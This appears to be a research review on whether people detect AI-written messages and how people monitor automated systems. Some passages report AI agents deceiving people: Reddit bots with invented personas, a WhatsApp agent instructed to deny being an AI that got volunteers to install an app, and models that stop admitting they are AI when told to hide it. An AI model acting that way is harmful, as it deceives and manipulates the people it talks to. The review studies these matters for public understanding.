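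The same reasoning applies to the assumption that a person wrote a message. That assumption was almost always correct until a few years ago, and it becomes less accurate as more people write with AI. Readers may not notice the change, because a fluent, friendly message contains few of Levine's triggers and most readers never find out who or what wrote it. The theory fits this case imperfectly because it is about deception, and a thank-you note written by a chatbot may mislead the reader only about how much effort the sender made.

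Some psychologists doubt that people believe others by default. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival account in which people use reliable cues when they have them, and otherwise guess that a message is honest because most messages are. Both accounts predict that people will often trust each other. But if people are guessing from how common deception is, they should become warier when they learn that AI-written messages are common.

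### Messages from Alex

*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two online experiments in which Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar tested whether people suspect AI in such messages. The first, in late 2024, involved 647 American adults, and the recruitment notice and instructions did not mention AI. Each participant read one of four ChatGPT-generated emails from someone called Alex: a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter for a data job or a colleague's feedback.

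Zhu and Molnar told one group that Alex had written the message unaided, and another that a chatbot had generated all of it. They told a third group that it could be either, and gave the fourth no information. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness. The table shows the average standardized rating, where higher means a better impression.

| What participants knew about the author | Impression of Alex |
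|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Could be Alex or a chatbot | 0.13 |
| A chatbot generated it | −0.94 |

People cared whether Alex had used AI. Those who knew that Alex had used it called Alex lazy and insincere. But people who had no information about whether Alex had used AI rated Alex as favorably as those who believed Alex had written every word.

The third group's ratings give a rough idea of how likely people thought AI use was once someone had raised the possibility. Their average lies about a fifth of the way from the "Alex wrote it" score to the chatbot score, as if they put the chance of AI use at about 20%. The same calculation gives about zero for the group given no information. Zhu and Molnar acknowledge that 20% may be too low, because people may give a sender the benefit of the doubt when a false accusation seems worse than being naive.

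The participants had reason to be more suspicious. About 46% said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. Yet on average they guessed that only 42% of Americans, and 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues, had ever done this.

Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and different messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, a post about an internship and a dating profile. This time they also asked participants how much effort the sender had made. Participants told nothing about the author assumed as much mental effort as those told that a person wrote the message.

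In The Conversation, Molnar writes that when people knew nothing about a message's author, those who used AI at least every other day formed essentially the same impressions as those who never used it. The researchers had expected frequent users to be more suspicious. When frequent users knew a message was AI-generated, they were slightly more forgiving. The frequent users in the article-reading study described earlier could recognise AI writing very accurately when told to look, so people may well be able to spot it without being in the habit of checking.

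This comparison is less precise than the main result. Only 22% of the first sample used AI that often, so the group without information probably included about 35 such people, too few to detect a small difference. The measure was also less sensitive for frequent users. They minded AI use less, so those who suspected it would have marked Alex down less than nonusers with the same suspicion.

### Missing suspicion is not a decline

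These experiments don't show that AI has made people less suspicious of what they read, because no earlier measurement shows that people were once more suspicious. Nonusers were as trusting as frequent users, which suggests that the suspicion was never there. Since suspicion was already close to zero, heavy use could hardly have reduced it further.

For the same reason, comparing the experiments, which were run seven months apart, is of little use for detecting a decline. The comparison could have shown a rise, and Zhu and Molnar ran the second experiment partly to look for one. They didn't find one, but the participants and messages had also changed.

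The results count against the hope that people will become suspicious simply by using AI more, and slightly against the educated-guess account of trust. In the first experiment, people who used AI more thought that others did too, but this didn't make them more suspicious of Alex. Molnar told Dolan that the next experiments would test whether high stakes or a bad personal experience makes people more watchful. University teachers have had both, and they are already so watchful that some accuse students of using AI for essays the students wrote themselves.

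All the messages were hypothetical, and nothing depended on judging them correctly. A parent who was really hiring a nanny would probably take more care than a participant earning a dollar. Participants also couldn't reply, so they couldn't ask Alex anything or notice an odd answer. They were all in the United States. The experiments compared messages written entirely by AI with messages written entirely by humans, whereas many people ask AI only to tidy up a draft.

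### Bots that went unnoticed

A field experiment on Reddit used real conversations instead of hypothetical messages, but it deceived people without their consent. Over four months, University of Zurich researchers had bots post 1,783 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The bots used invented identities and personal stories, and The Decoder reports that the most successful version changed people's minds 18% of the time. In their draft paper, quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments.

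The forum's users learned of the experiment when the moderators announced it in April 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The lack of public complaints across 1,783 comments is striking, but users who suspected a bot could have ignored it or voted it down. The forum's extensive civility rules may also have discouraged accusations, and the report that nobody complained comes from researchers who had an interest in the bots passing as human.

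*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2025 investigation of scams that win a victim's affection before asking for money, included a smaller but longer experiment, a simulation on WhatsApp. Every day for a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, one a trained person and the other an undisclosed AI agent. The volunteers thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online. The agent waited before replying, added small typos, went offline at night and had instructions to deny being an AI.

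After seven days, the volunteers reported more emotional trust in the agent than in the person. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the agent and 18% for the person. Some had briefly doubted that the agent was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but a week of contact evidently did not expose it as a machine. The sample was small, though, and the volunteers had more reason to trust partners they met through a university study than a stranger messaging them on a dating app.

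Video gives people more to notice. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), researchers put people on video calls with an AI agent without identifying it as one, then told them and asked how long they had taken to realise. Some said less than ten seconds, citing lag or strange facial movements, and others had never realised. Participants may have overstated their suspicion, since it is easy to remember being suspicious after learning that you should have been.

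### When people do ask

People sometimes suspect that they are talking to an AI when the other party is human. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations on an Indian crisis helpline where human counselors answered without AI assistance. Clients suspected that they were talking to an AI in 1.5% of the conversations, and the rate rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

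This is the clearest evidence that suspicion increased over time. Growing familiarity with AI could plausibly explain the increase, but Shah and colleagues did not record how much individual clients used AI, and the mix of clients or the pace of the service could also have changed. The helpline also opened many chats with clearly marked automated messages, so some clients may have been reacting to those and been partly right. Nearly all the other suspicions were false alarms, so we can't tell from them whether the same clients would have recognized a real bot.

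Common triggers were a counselor leaving a question unanswered, repeating phrases, or replying slowly or impersonally. Unlike the triggers on Levine's list, these suggest automation more than dishonesty. But a busy person following a script also does all of these things, and a good chatbot may avoid them.

In 84% of the conversations where the client was suspicious, the counselor offered reassurance, for example by insisting they were not an AI. After that, 55% of the clients seemed less suspicious and another 28% moved on. So a simple denial was usually enough, and accepting one is reasonable on a helpline staffed by people. But a bot can make the same denial, as the WhatsApp agent had instructions to do.

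*RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined both how people ask and how machines answer. In a representative survey of 503 people in the UK, 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. This is compatible with the near-total lack of suspicion in Zhu and Molnar's experiments, because a person who was unsure once, while using a bank's chat window, would answer yes even if they had read thousands of messages since without wondering. People also expect bots in customer service, but probably don't expect a friend's thank-you note to be written by one.

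The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries a series of imagined conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life or background, 11% set a task, such as a video call, and 3% tried a trick, such as telling the machine to ignore its instructions. The remaining 37% didn't explicitly probe. Some of those participants had misunderstood the question, but others tried to verify the situation in another way or ended the conversation.

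People with more experience of AI were more likely to ask directly whether the other party was a machine and less likely to use tricks to find out. This is slight evidence that exposure changes how people check. It doesn't show whether exposure makes them check more often, because everyone had been told to check.

People were least likely to ask directly in the scenarios involving deception, including dating and scams, where a wrong guess could harm them most. On a dating app, asking risks insulting a real person (a false alarm, in signal detection theory), so people may hold back even when they are suspicious.

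A direct question also works only if the machine answers truthfully. Across 17 text models, the share of direct questions that led to a clear admission ranged from 8% to 92%. A single instruction to hide the truth brought even the best models below 30%. Someone who suspects a scam would do better to follow Levine's general advice on lies and compare the story with outside evidence. For example, they could call the charity on its published number instead of asking "Charlie from the charity" whether he is real.

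### Companions that people know are machines

Users of companion apps start out knowing that they are talking to software. The concern is that this knowledge fades, or stops mattering to them, over weeks of affectionate conversation. These are different changes, since someone might say goodnight to a chatbot every evening and worry about hurting its feelings but still answer correctly when asked what it is.

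There is very little evidence that people become less aware over time that they are talking to a machine. *RealityTest* includes companions and role-play among the situations where people can lose track of what they are talking to, and describes users who become more disoriented over time. But only 7 of its 356 classified reports concerned such cases, and some came from Reddit threads that the researchers had chosen because people were discussing this confusion. These reports show that people can lose track, but not how often it happens or how long it takes.

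The week on WhatsApp is suggestive because the volunteers quickly became attached to the agent. They sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". But they believed it was a person, so they could not have forgotten that it was a machine. A proper test would follow new users of companion chatbots for some months and compare them with people randomly assigned to a plainer chatbot. The researchers could only occasionally ask users what they thought they were talking to, because each question would remind them that it was a machine.

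### Labels and reminders

Labels could help readers who wouldn't think to ask whether a message came from a machine, but senders have little reason to add them voluntarily. Zhu and Molnar found a penalty for disclosing AI use. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found one in an experiment with 547 people, and it applied to messages written with AI assistance as well as to wholly generated ones. Senders who don't disclose AI use avoid the penalty and, judging by Zhu and Molnar's results, are unlikely to be suspected.

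Labelling a chatbot as an AI may tell people nothing new if they have chosen to use it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people talked with a persuasive chatbot. One group first saw a label identifying it as an AI, another saw a disclosure that it was trying to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Afterwards, 98% of the control group correctly said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% in the other two groups.

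Disclosing the chatbot's intent, on the other hand, made it less persuasive. People couldn't have worked out that intent from knowing that the chatbot was an AI. Those who were told the intent exchanged more messages with the chatbot than the others did.

Whether people remembered seeing a label was a poor measure of whether it had worked. In the control group, which was shown no AI label, 29.5% said they had seen one. They may have assumed there was a label because they knew they had talked to an AI. A company that surveys its users about whether they noticed its warnings could therefore get positive results even if it had shown none.

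These results are only indirect evidence about repeated reminders, because each participant saw one notice before one conversation. According to truth-default theory, a warning from a third party can trigger suspicion, but the suspicion fades if nothing sustains it. A notice on the first day might therefore have little effect by the third month, which is some reason to repeat it. Reminders would also help companion users who lose awareness that they are talking to a machine, though there may not be many of them.

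The argument against repeating the reminder is that most chatbot users already know they are talking to a machine. A user who is attached to a companion may know that it is software, and if so, another reminder would not change the attachment. People may also learn to dismiss a notice that never contains anything new. A reminder about the system's purpose, such as keeping the user talking or selling a subscription, might hold their attention better. The persuasion experiment supports that idea for a single conversation, but a companion's users would see the same notice for months.

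## How reliable machines lower the monitoring they get

Much of what psychologists know about how people check machines comes from studies of workers such as pilots, radar operators and factory staff, who spent hours watching equipment that nearly always worked. These workers may miss a failure because they are tired or bored, because failures are so rare that they no longer expect one, because experience has taught them to trust the machine, or because they are busy with something else. Each of these causes leads people to catch fewer failures, so it takes a carefully designed experiment to tell them apart.

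### Long watches

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed submarines. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in equal steps, one per second. The pointer jumped two steps at once only a dozen times each half-hour, and the watcher had to press a key each time. After the first half-hour people missed noticeably more of the double jumps, though the jumps were no harder to see. This decline in detection is called the vigilance decrement.

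Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers automate a process partly because people are unreliable, and then ask people to watch the automation for rare faults. Mackworth's work suggests that even a highly motivated person can't do that well for more than about half an hour. A recent commentary, *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that nobody can keep up perfect attention at all.

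In 1979 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman reported that watchers became less able over time to tell signals from other events when the events came quickly and each had to be compared with a standard held in memory. In easier tasks, watchers mostly became more reluctant to respond.

Mackworth's clock test involved no automation, so trust in a machine can't explain his results. In the best-known experiment on complacency, people who had been watching for equally long caught very different shares of the failures, a difference that time on watch can't explain.

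### Rare targets

People also miss things because those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target. When the researchers cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

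It differs from the vigilance decrement. In vigilance studies the signal soon disappears, whereas a medical scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A radiologist can miss a rare tumor even in the first scan of the morning, with no time limit. Someone reading a chatbot's answer is in much the same position, since the answer also stays on the screen.

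The effect matters because the most important targets are often very rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the share of cases containing a target well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Even experts are affected. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same mammograms in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where few scans contain one, but only 12% when cancers were common. Other researchers have found the effect in airport security officers and in drivers watching for hazards, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as stubborn.

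How often each kind of target appears also matters. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who checks an AI system's work could likewise become good at catching its usual mistakes and still miss an unusual one.

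Psychologists first explained the effect as a change in how searchers judge evidence, with searchers needing stronger evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a 2026 paper, proposes instead that searchers disengage more often when targets are rare, and miss them because they are thinking about something else. Counting misses can't show which explanation is right. Similarly, a checker who skips four answers in ten can look like one who checks them all but needs stronger evidence to report an error.

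A high miss rate can also reflect sound judgement. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The researchers told the students how common the cancerous cells would be. When the figure was 10%, students missed 51.1% of them on average. By the formula for the best criterion given earlier, someone with a d' of 2 who minds misses and false alarms equally should miss about 54% of the targets at that rate. The students were working for course credit and had no patient to worry about. In a clinic, where a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, the same criterion would be far too strict.

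Adding more students and taking a majority vote would not have caught more targets. Epping and colleagues show why with a calculation. If each of three people independently catches a target with probability q, the chance that at least two of them catch it is q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is smaller than q whenever q is below one half. The students' q was 0.489, so a majority vote of three would catch about 48.4% of the targets, slightly fewer than one student alone. In the actual data, majority votes of seven also missed more targets than individuals did.

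The second study took place on a platform where people label medical images for money and a place on a leaderboard. In the main stream, 20% of the images were cancerous. The researchers mixed in a second stream, on which workers received feedback, and made either 20% or 50% of its images cancerous. Workers who saw the 50% stream missed fewer cancers in the main one. The feedback cases had evidently changed how readily they judged an image cancerous, even though the main task was the same. This is worrying for anyone who checks AI outputs. They get no feedback on the errors they miss, so a system will usually seem more accurate than it is.

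### Learned trust

In this literature, trust means roughly the expectation that a machine will do its job. People learn it from experience, which can mislead them when failures are rare. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* says that operators of systems that fail once every 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure. Someone who worked with such a system 2,000 hours a year for 40 years would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it fail.

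Ordinary learning may be enough to produce this pattern, even if the operator isn't lazy. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a simple simulated neural network that reproduces several of the main findings, including the decline in monitoring under automation and the benefit of occasionally handing the task back to the operator.

People who trust an automated system more tend to look at it less, according to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. But some researchers measure trust by tracking people's eyes and counting how often they look at the machine. In those studies, the link between trust and looking is true by definition, so it isn't evidence that either one causes the other.

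Trust in automation at work may also depend on more than its record of success. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers using real automation, found that those who rarely intervened differed from those who often did mainly in understanding the system better. The two groups thought it about equally reliable, but those who rarely intervened trusted it more and were more content to let it run unmonitored. Some of them may have been too relaxed, while others may have known what the system would do next and so had little need to watch it closely.

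### The founding experiment

By the 1980s, NASA's system for classifying aircraft incidents had a category called complacency, for crews who stopped being vigilant because they wrongly assumed that all was well. But nobody had shown in a controlled experiment that automation caused this. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues set out to show it in an experiment with 24 adults, described in their technical report *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992).

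Each participant did three jobs at once on a computer, loosely modelled on a pilot's. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the middle of a window. They also turned pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. Finally, they watched four temperature and pressure gauges and pressed a key if a pointer shifted from its normal position. Participants practised all three jobs by hand, and then a program took over the gauges.

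Sixteen faults occurred on the gauges at unpredictable times in every 10-minute block. When the program caught one, a red light came on and the program fixed it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green light marked "OK" stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and respond. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, since the gauges were automated. They also said that the program was not completely reliable and that participants were responsible for anything it missed.

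Everyone worked through 12 blocks, spread over four half-hour sessions. The experiment varied how many faults the program caught, and whether that number changed.

| Program's reliability | Faults it caught per block | Faults left to the participant | How participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 | 2 | Catch rate stayed low |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 | 7 | Catch rate stayed low |
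| Alternating every block | 14, then 9, or the reverse | 2, then 7, or the reverse | Catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block |

The alternating program left participants an average of 4.5 faults per block to catch, midway between the two constant versions. So the alternating group did not do better merely because more failures kept its participants alert.

Parasuraman and colleagues had expected this result because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again under the same conditions strengthens that view. People therefore have reason to reconsider their view of a program that performs well for ten minutes and poorly for the next ten, but not of one that always performs the same way.

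Before the experiment, the two groups had been equally good at the gauges when working by hand. They did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off. The constant-reliability group then improved, but it never reached the level of the group that had used the alternating program.

In this experiment, constant performance by the program seems to have lowered participants' catch rate. People often summarise the result as showing that operators stop watching a reliable machine, but participants whose program missed seven faults out of 16, which is unreliable by any ordinary standard, did not do significantly better than those with the good program. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference, however. If the groups were of equal size, only six people used each constant version, and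 those with the good one had just two chances per block to catch a fault it had missed.

The full paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), covers two experiments and 40 people. It reports that the gap began at about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant.

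### Something else to do

People watching only the gauges had just as much opportunity to learn that the program usually worked, and just as much time to get bored, yet they still caught its failures, so neither learned trust nor boredom was enough by itself to lower the catch rate. Learned trust seems to matter when a person has several things to attend to and must decide which can safely be left alone.

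In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks at a time. They had the program make occasional small errors and asked participants to note them and report them afterwards. Participants reported only 50% of the errors in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. These figures depend on memory as well as attention, and each comes from a group of six.

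Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed and centred their theory on attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, where people follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence themselves. This makes sense if complacency is a way of dividing limited attention, because even a skilled pilot with four things to do has to neglect one of them at any given moment.

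The effect of reliability itself has been hard to establish. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays at once. The displays were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. People detected about the same share of failures at all three levels, but a smaller share when the workload was high. Together with the lack of a difference between the two constant programs in 1992, this suggests that workload matters more than reliability when reliability is between about 55% and 95%. Reliability may have a larger effect when failures are much rarer, as in the 1% condition of the visual search experiments. A good AI system could well make errors that rarely in routine work.

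More recent studies fit the attention account and add to it. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, an air traffic control experiment from 2025, participants had one aid that highlighted aircraft that might be on conflicting courses and another that took over more of the decision. They were worse at noticing when the second aid failed if the highlighting had failed too. They seem to have used the highlighting to decide where to look, so they paid little attention to conflicts it left unmarked. An extra automated system is a weak safeguard against another's failures if people rely on it to tell them when to check.

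*Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined results from many studies of cars that steer and control their speed but still need a driver to watch the road. Nobody assigns a driver a second task, but drivers were more likely to glance away and do other things when the system was on. This makes the gauges-only result of 1993 less reassuring. People whose only task is to watch may catch nearly everything in a laboratory, but elsewhere they tend to find something else to do. The same must be true of many office workers who use AI, since they usually use it to save time for other work.

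People don't always rely more on a machine when they are tired or have used it for a long time. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment in which participants tried to detect underwater threats with an automatic aid. They used the aid to a reasonably appropriate degree, and fatigue didn't change how much they used it, but they became more confident in their false alarms when tired. Their trust in the aid fell over the course of the study, though the design couldn't separate the effect of fatigue from that of use.

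### When a check is worth its cost

Some of this neglect may be sensible. Checking takes time, and a person who checks everything a good machine does has gained little by using it. The simplest model assumes that a check always finds an error if there is one. It is then worth checking an output when

p × L > c

where p is the expected error rate, L is the loss from a missed error and c is the cost of a check.

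Suppose a shop manager uses an AI system to write product descriptions. A wrong description costs the shop $40 in refunds, and reading one carefully takes $2 worth of her time. She should check as long as she expects more than one description in 20 to be wrong, because $2 is one-twentieth of $40.

At first she expects one in ten descriptions to be wrong. After seeing n without an error, she lowers her estimate to 1/(10 + n). Bayes' rule gives exactly this estimate if her first guess carries the same weight as having seen ten earlier descriptions, one of them wrong.

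| Clean descriptions so far | Estimated error rate | Expected saving from checking the next one | Cost of checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10 | $4.00 | $2 |
| 5 | 1/15 | $2.67 | $2 |
| 10 | 1/20 | $2.00 | $2 |
| 11 | 1/21 | $1.90 | $2 |

After ten descriptions with no errors, she reaches the threshold where the benefit of checking equals the effort it takes. If she still checks when the two are equal, she reads the eleventh description, finds nothing wrong and stops checking.

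She hasn't been careless so far, but checking was her only source of information. Suppose the supplier changes the model and one description in five is now wrong. Each description she leaves unread then costs the shop $8 on average, four times the price of a check. But because she no longer checks, her estimate of the error rate will stay at 1/21 until the errors become obvious in some other way, such as through customer complaints.

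She might also have stopped too soon with a system that never changed. If the true error rate is one in ten, she should keep checking everything, but about 31% of the time (0.9 to the power of 11) she will see 11 descriptions in a row without an error and stop. If she had found one error, her estimate after n checked descriptions would have been 2/(10 + n), and she would not have reached the threshold until the thirtieth. Two managers with the same system and the same rule could therefore end up with very different habits because one of them happened to see a mistake in the first week.

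Checking catches errors, and it also shows her whether the system is still as good as she thinks. The model leaves out this second benefit. If she kept reading one description in 20, chosen at random, it would cost her an average of 10 cents per description. After the system got worse, she would find her first error after about 100 descriptions. She would have missed about 19 others by then, but she would at least have found out about the change. So the model supports cutting back heavily on checks as a system proves reliable. It gives little support to stopping altogether when the system might change, and AI companies change their systems often.

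Checks also miss some errors. If H is the catch rate, the condition becomes p × H × L > c, and the threshold error rate rises to c/(H × L). In the visual search results, people caught 93% of targets when half the pictures had one, and 70% when 1% did. Those catch rates would put the manager's threshold at 5.4% and 7.1%, respectively. Rare errors therefore discourage checking both because there is less to find and because people are less likely to find it.

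### How often one ought to look

The British engineering psychologist Neville Moray used this kind of reasoning to criticise research on complacency. Complacent people, by definition, look less often than they should, so judging someone complacent requires a standard for how often they should look. In 2000, he and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes this passage in a discussion of accident investigations.

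A missed fault doesn't by itself show that someone checked too rarely. SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, explains that detection depends on how clear the signal is and on the person's criterion for reporting it, whereas complacency concerns how often the person looks. Even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some faults. In the 1992 experiment, a fault disappeared after 10 seconds if the participant missed it. A participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds and recognised every fault they saw would have caught half of them. Catching 80% would have required a glance every 12.5 seconds for two hours, while also steering and pumping fuel. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on those other tasks but didn't specify how much steering accuracy to give up to catch a fault, so we can't say how often participants should have checked.

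By Moray's standard, the founding experiment did not demonstrate complacency, because it recorded detections and had no model of ideal monitoring to compare them with. Its results do partly answer his objection, though. The group with the alternating program caught far more failures, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no sign that they steered worse, managed fuel worse or responded more slowly. If their performance on those tasks was in fact no worse, the other participants could have caught more failures without neglecting anything else, so their monitoring was worse than an available alternative, even if the best possible schedule is unknown. But a small study can easily miss a small drop in performance, and extra glances may have taken effort that none of these measures recorded.

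Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to answer the objection. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and worked out which had the lowest penalty. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have, but their efficiency improved over time. If a run of good performance had made them complacent, their efficiency should have fallen. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

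Their conclusion depends on the penalties they chose, and a different penalty for a missed fault might have led to a different conclusion. It is also a little surprising that the best strategy ignored reliability, since the shop manager's strategy depends almost entirely on it. Still, this is the sort of analysis Moray asked for, and it reversed the usual reading of the data.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) addressed the objection in another way. Their participants ran a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person had to look at to confirm each diagnosis, so they could count how many the person skipped. By this measure, participants did not check the aid enough. This is stronger evidence than a missed signal because it compares what people looked at with a definite standard. But that standard is a complete check,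 and someone who thinks the aid is nearly always right could still argue that a complete check every time isn't worth the trouble.

Researchers can set a clearer standard for aids that give advice on one case at a time. If they know how accurate the aid and the unaided person are, they can calculate how much the person should depend on the aid to get the most cases right. By this standard, people usually depend on automation too little. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study, people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants, so they fall further short of the ideal. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, also from 2025, adds that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is. This may be because they expect a machine to be perfect and judge it harshly when it errs.

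The finding that people give too much weight to their own judgement seems to contradict the idea that reliable machines make people complacent. Both may be true, because the tasks differ in how much effort it takes to stay involved. A person judging a case with an aid's advice on the screen already has an opinion, and overruling the aid takes no extra work. Someone monitoring gauges has to stop doing something else to look. So people may rely too much on a judgement they have already formed, and still put too little effort into forming one when they are busy. If so, asking whether people trust machines too much is less useful than asking how much extra work a check would take at the moment they might make it.

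There is some sign that people oversee current AI systems roughly as the cost-benefit model recommends. Users in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had and how confident they felt. Some lapses still went unnoticed, and a user who doesn't notice a lapse has no reason to feel less confident the next time.

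## Checking a machine compared with checking a person

The classic complacency experiments had no human partner for comparison. Someone who missed a gauge fault while a program ran the gauges might also have missed it if a colleague had been running them. To find out whether people check machines less than they check other people, researchers have to compare a machine with a person who works equally well, and measure how the difference changes as people gain experience with each.

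### Trust before and after an error

A long-standing account holds that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so their trust drops sharply when a machine makes a mistake. On this account, a colleague's mistake has little effect because people already expect colleagues to make some. The psychologist Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2002. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, compared how people come to trust other people and automated aids, and suggested designing the aids so that people respond to them more as they would to a person. If the account is right, people would check a machine too little before its first visible error and perhaps too much afterwards.

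*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how people respond after seeing forecasting errors. In the first of its five studies, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the true result. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the results. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

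The model was clearly better at this task. But people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had watched it beat them.

The fourth study is more informative about how people judge a partner, because its 354 participants chose between the model and another person. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.30 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.86 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in the other person also fell, from 3.11 to 2.79, among those who had seen only that person's forecasts. These drops are fairly similar, though the person had made larger errors. In the first study, where the human forecaster was the participant, confidence in the model fell by 0.55 and self-confidence by only 0.23. People may therefore seem harsh toward machines partly because they are lenient toward themselves.

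### People who prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer a machine's advice from the start. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved toward it:

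weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears an estimate of 163 and settles on 151 has moved 8 of the 20 pounds toward that estimate, giving it a weight of 40%.

| Task | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
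| Forecasting a song's position in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting whether someone would like a date | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers who study judgement to predict the results of the dating task. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice, the opposite of what happened.

The main difference between the two sets of studies is that Logg's participants never saw how well the algorithm had performed. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's studies, people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. So both teams found that people are willing to rely on an algorithm before they see it make mistakes.

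Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose estimate they would use instead. Logg and colleagues repeated one of Dietvorst's tasks without showing anyone's past performance. They found that 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own.

The kind of task also matters. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Sales forecasts meet both conditions. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a small average aversion to AI among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They say this aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

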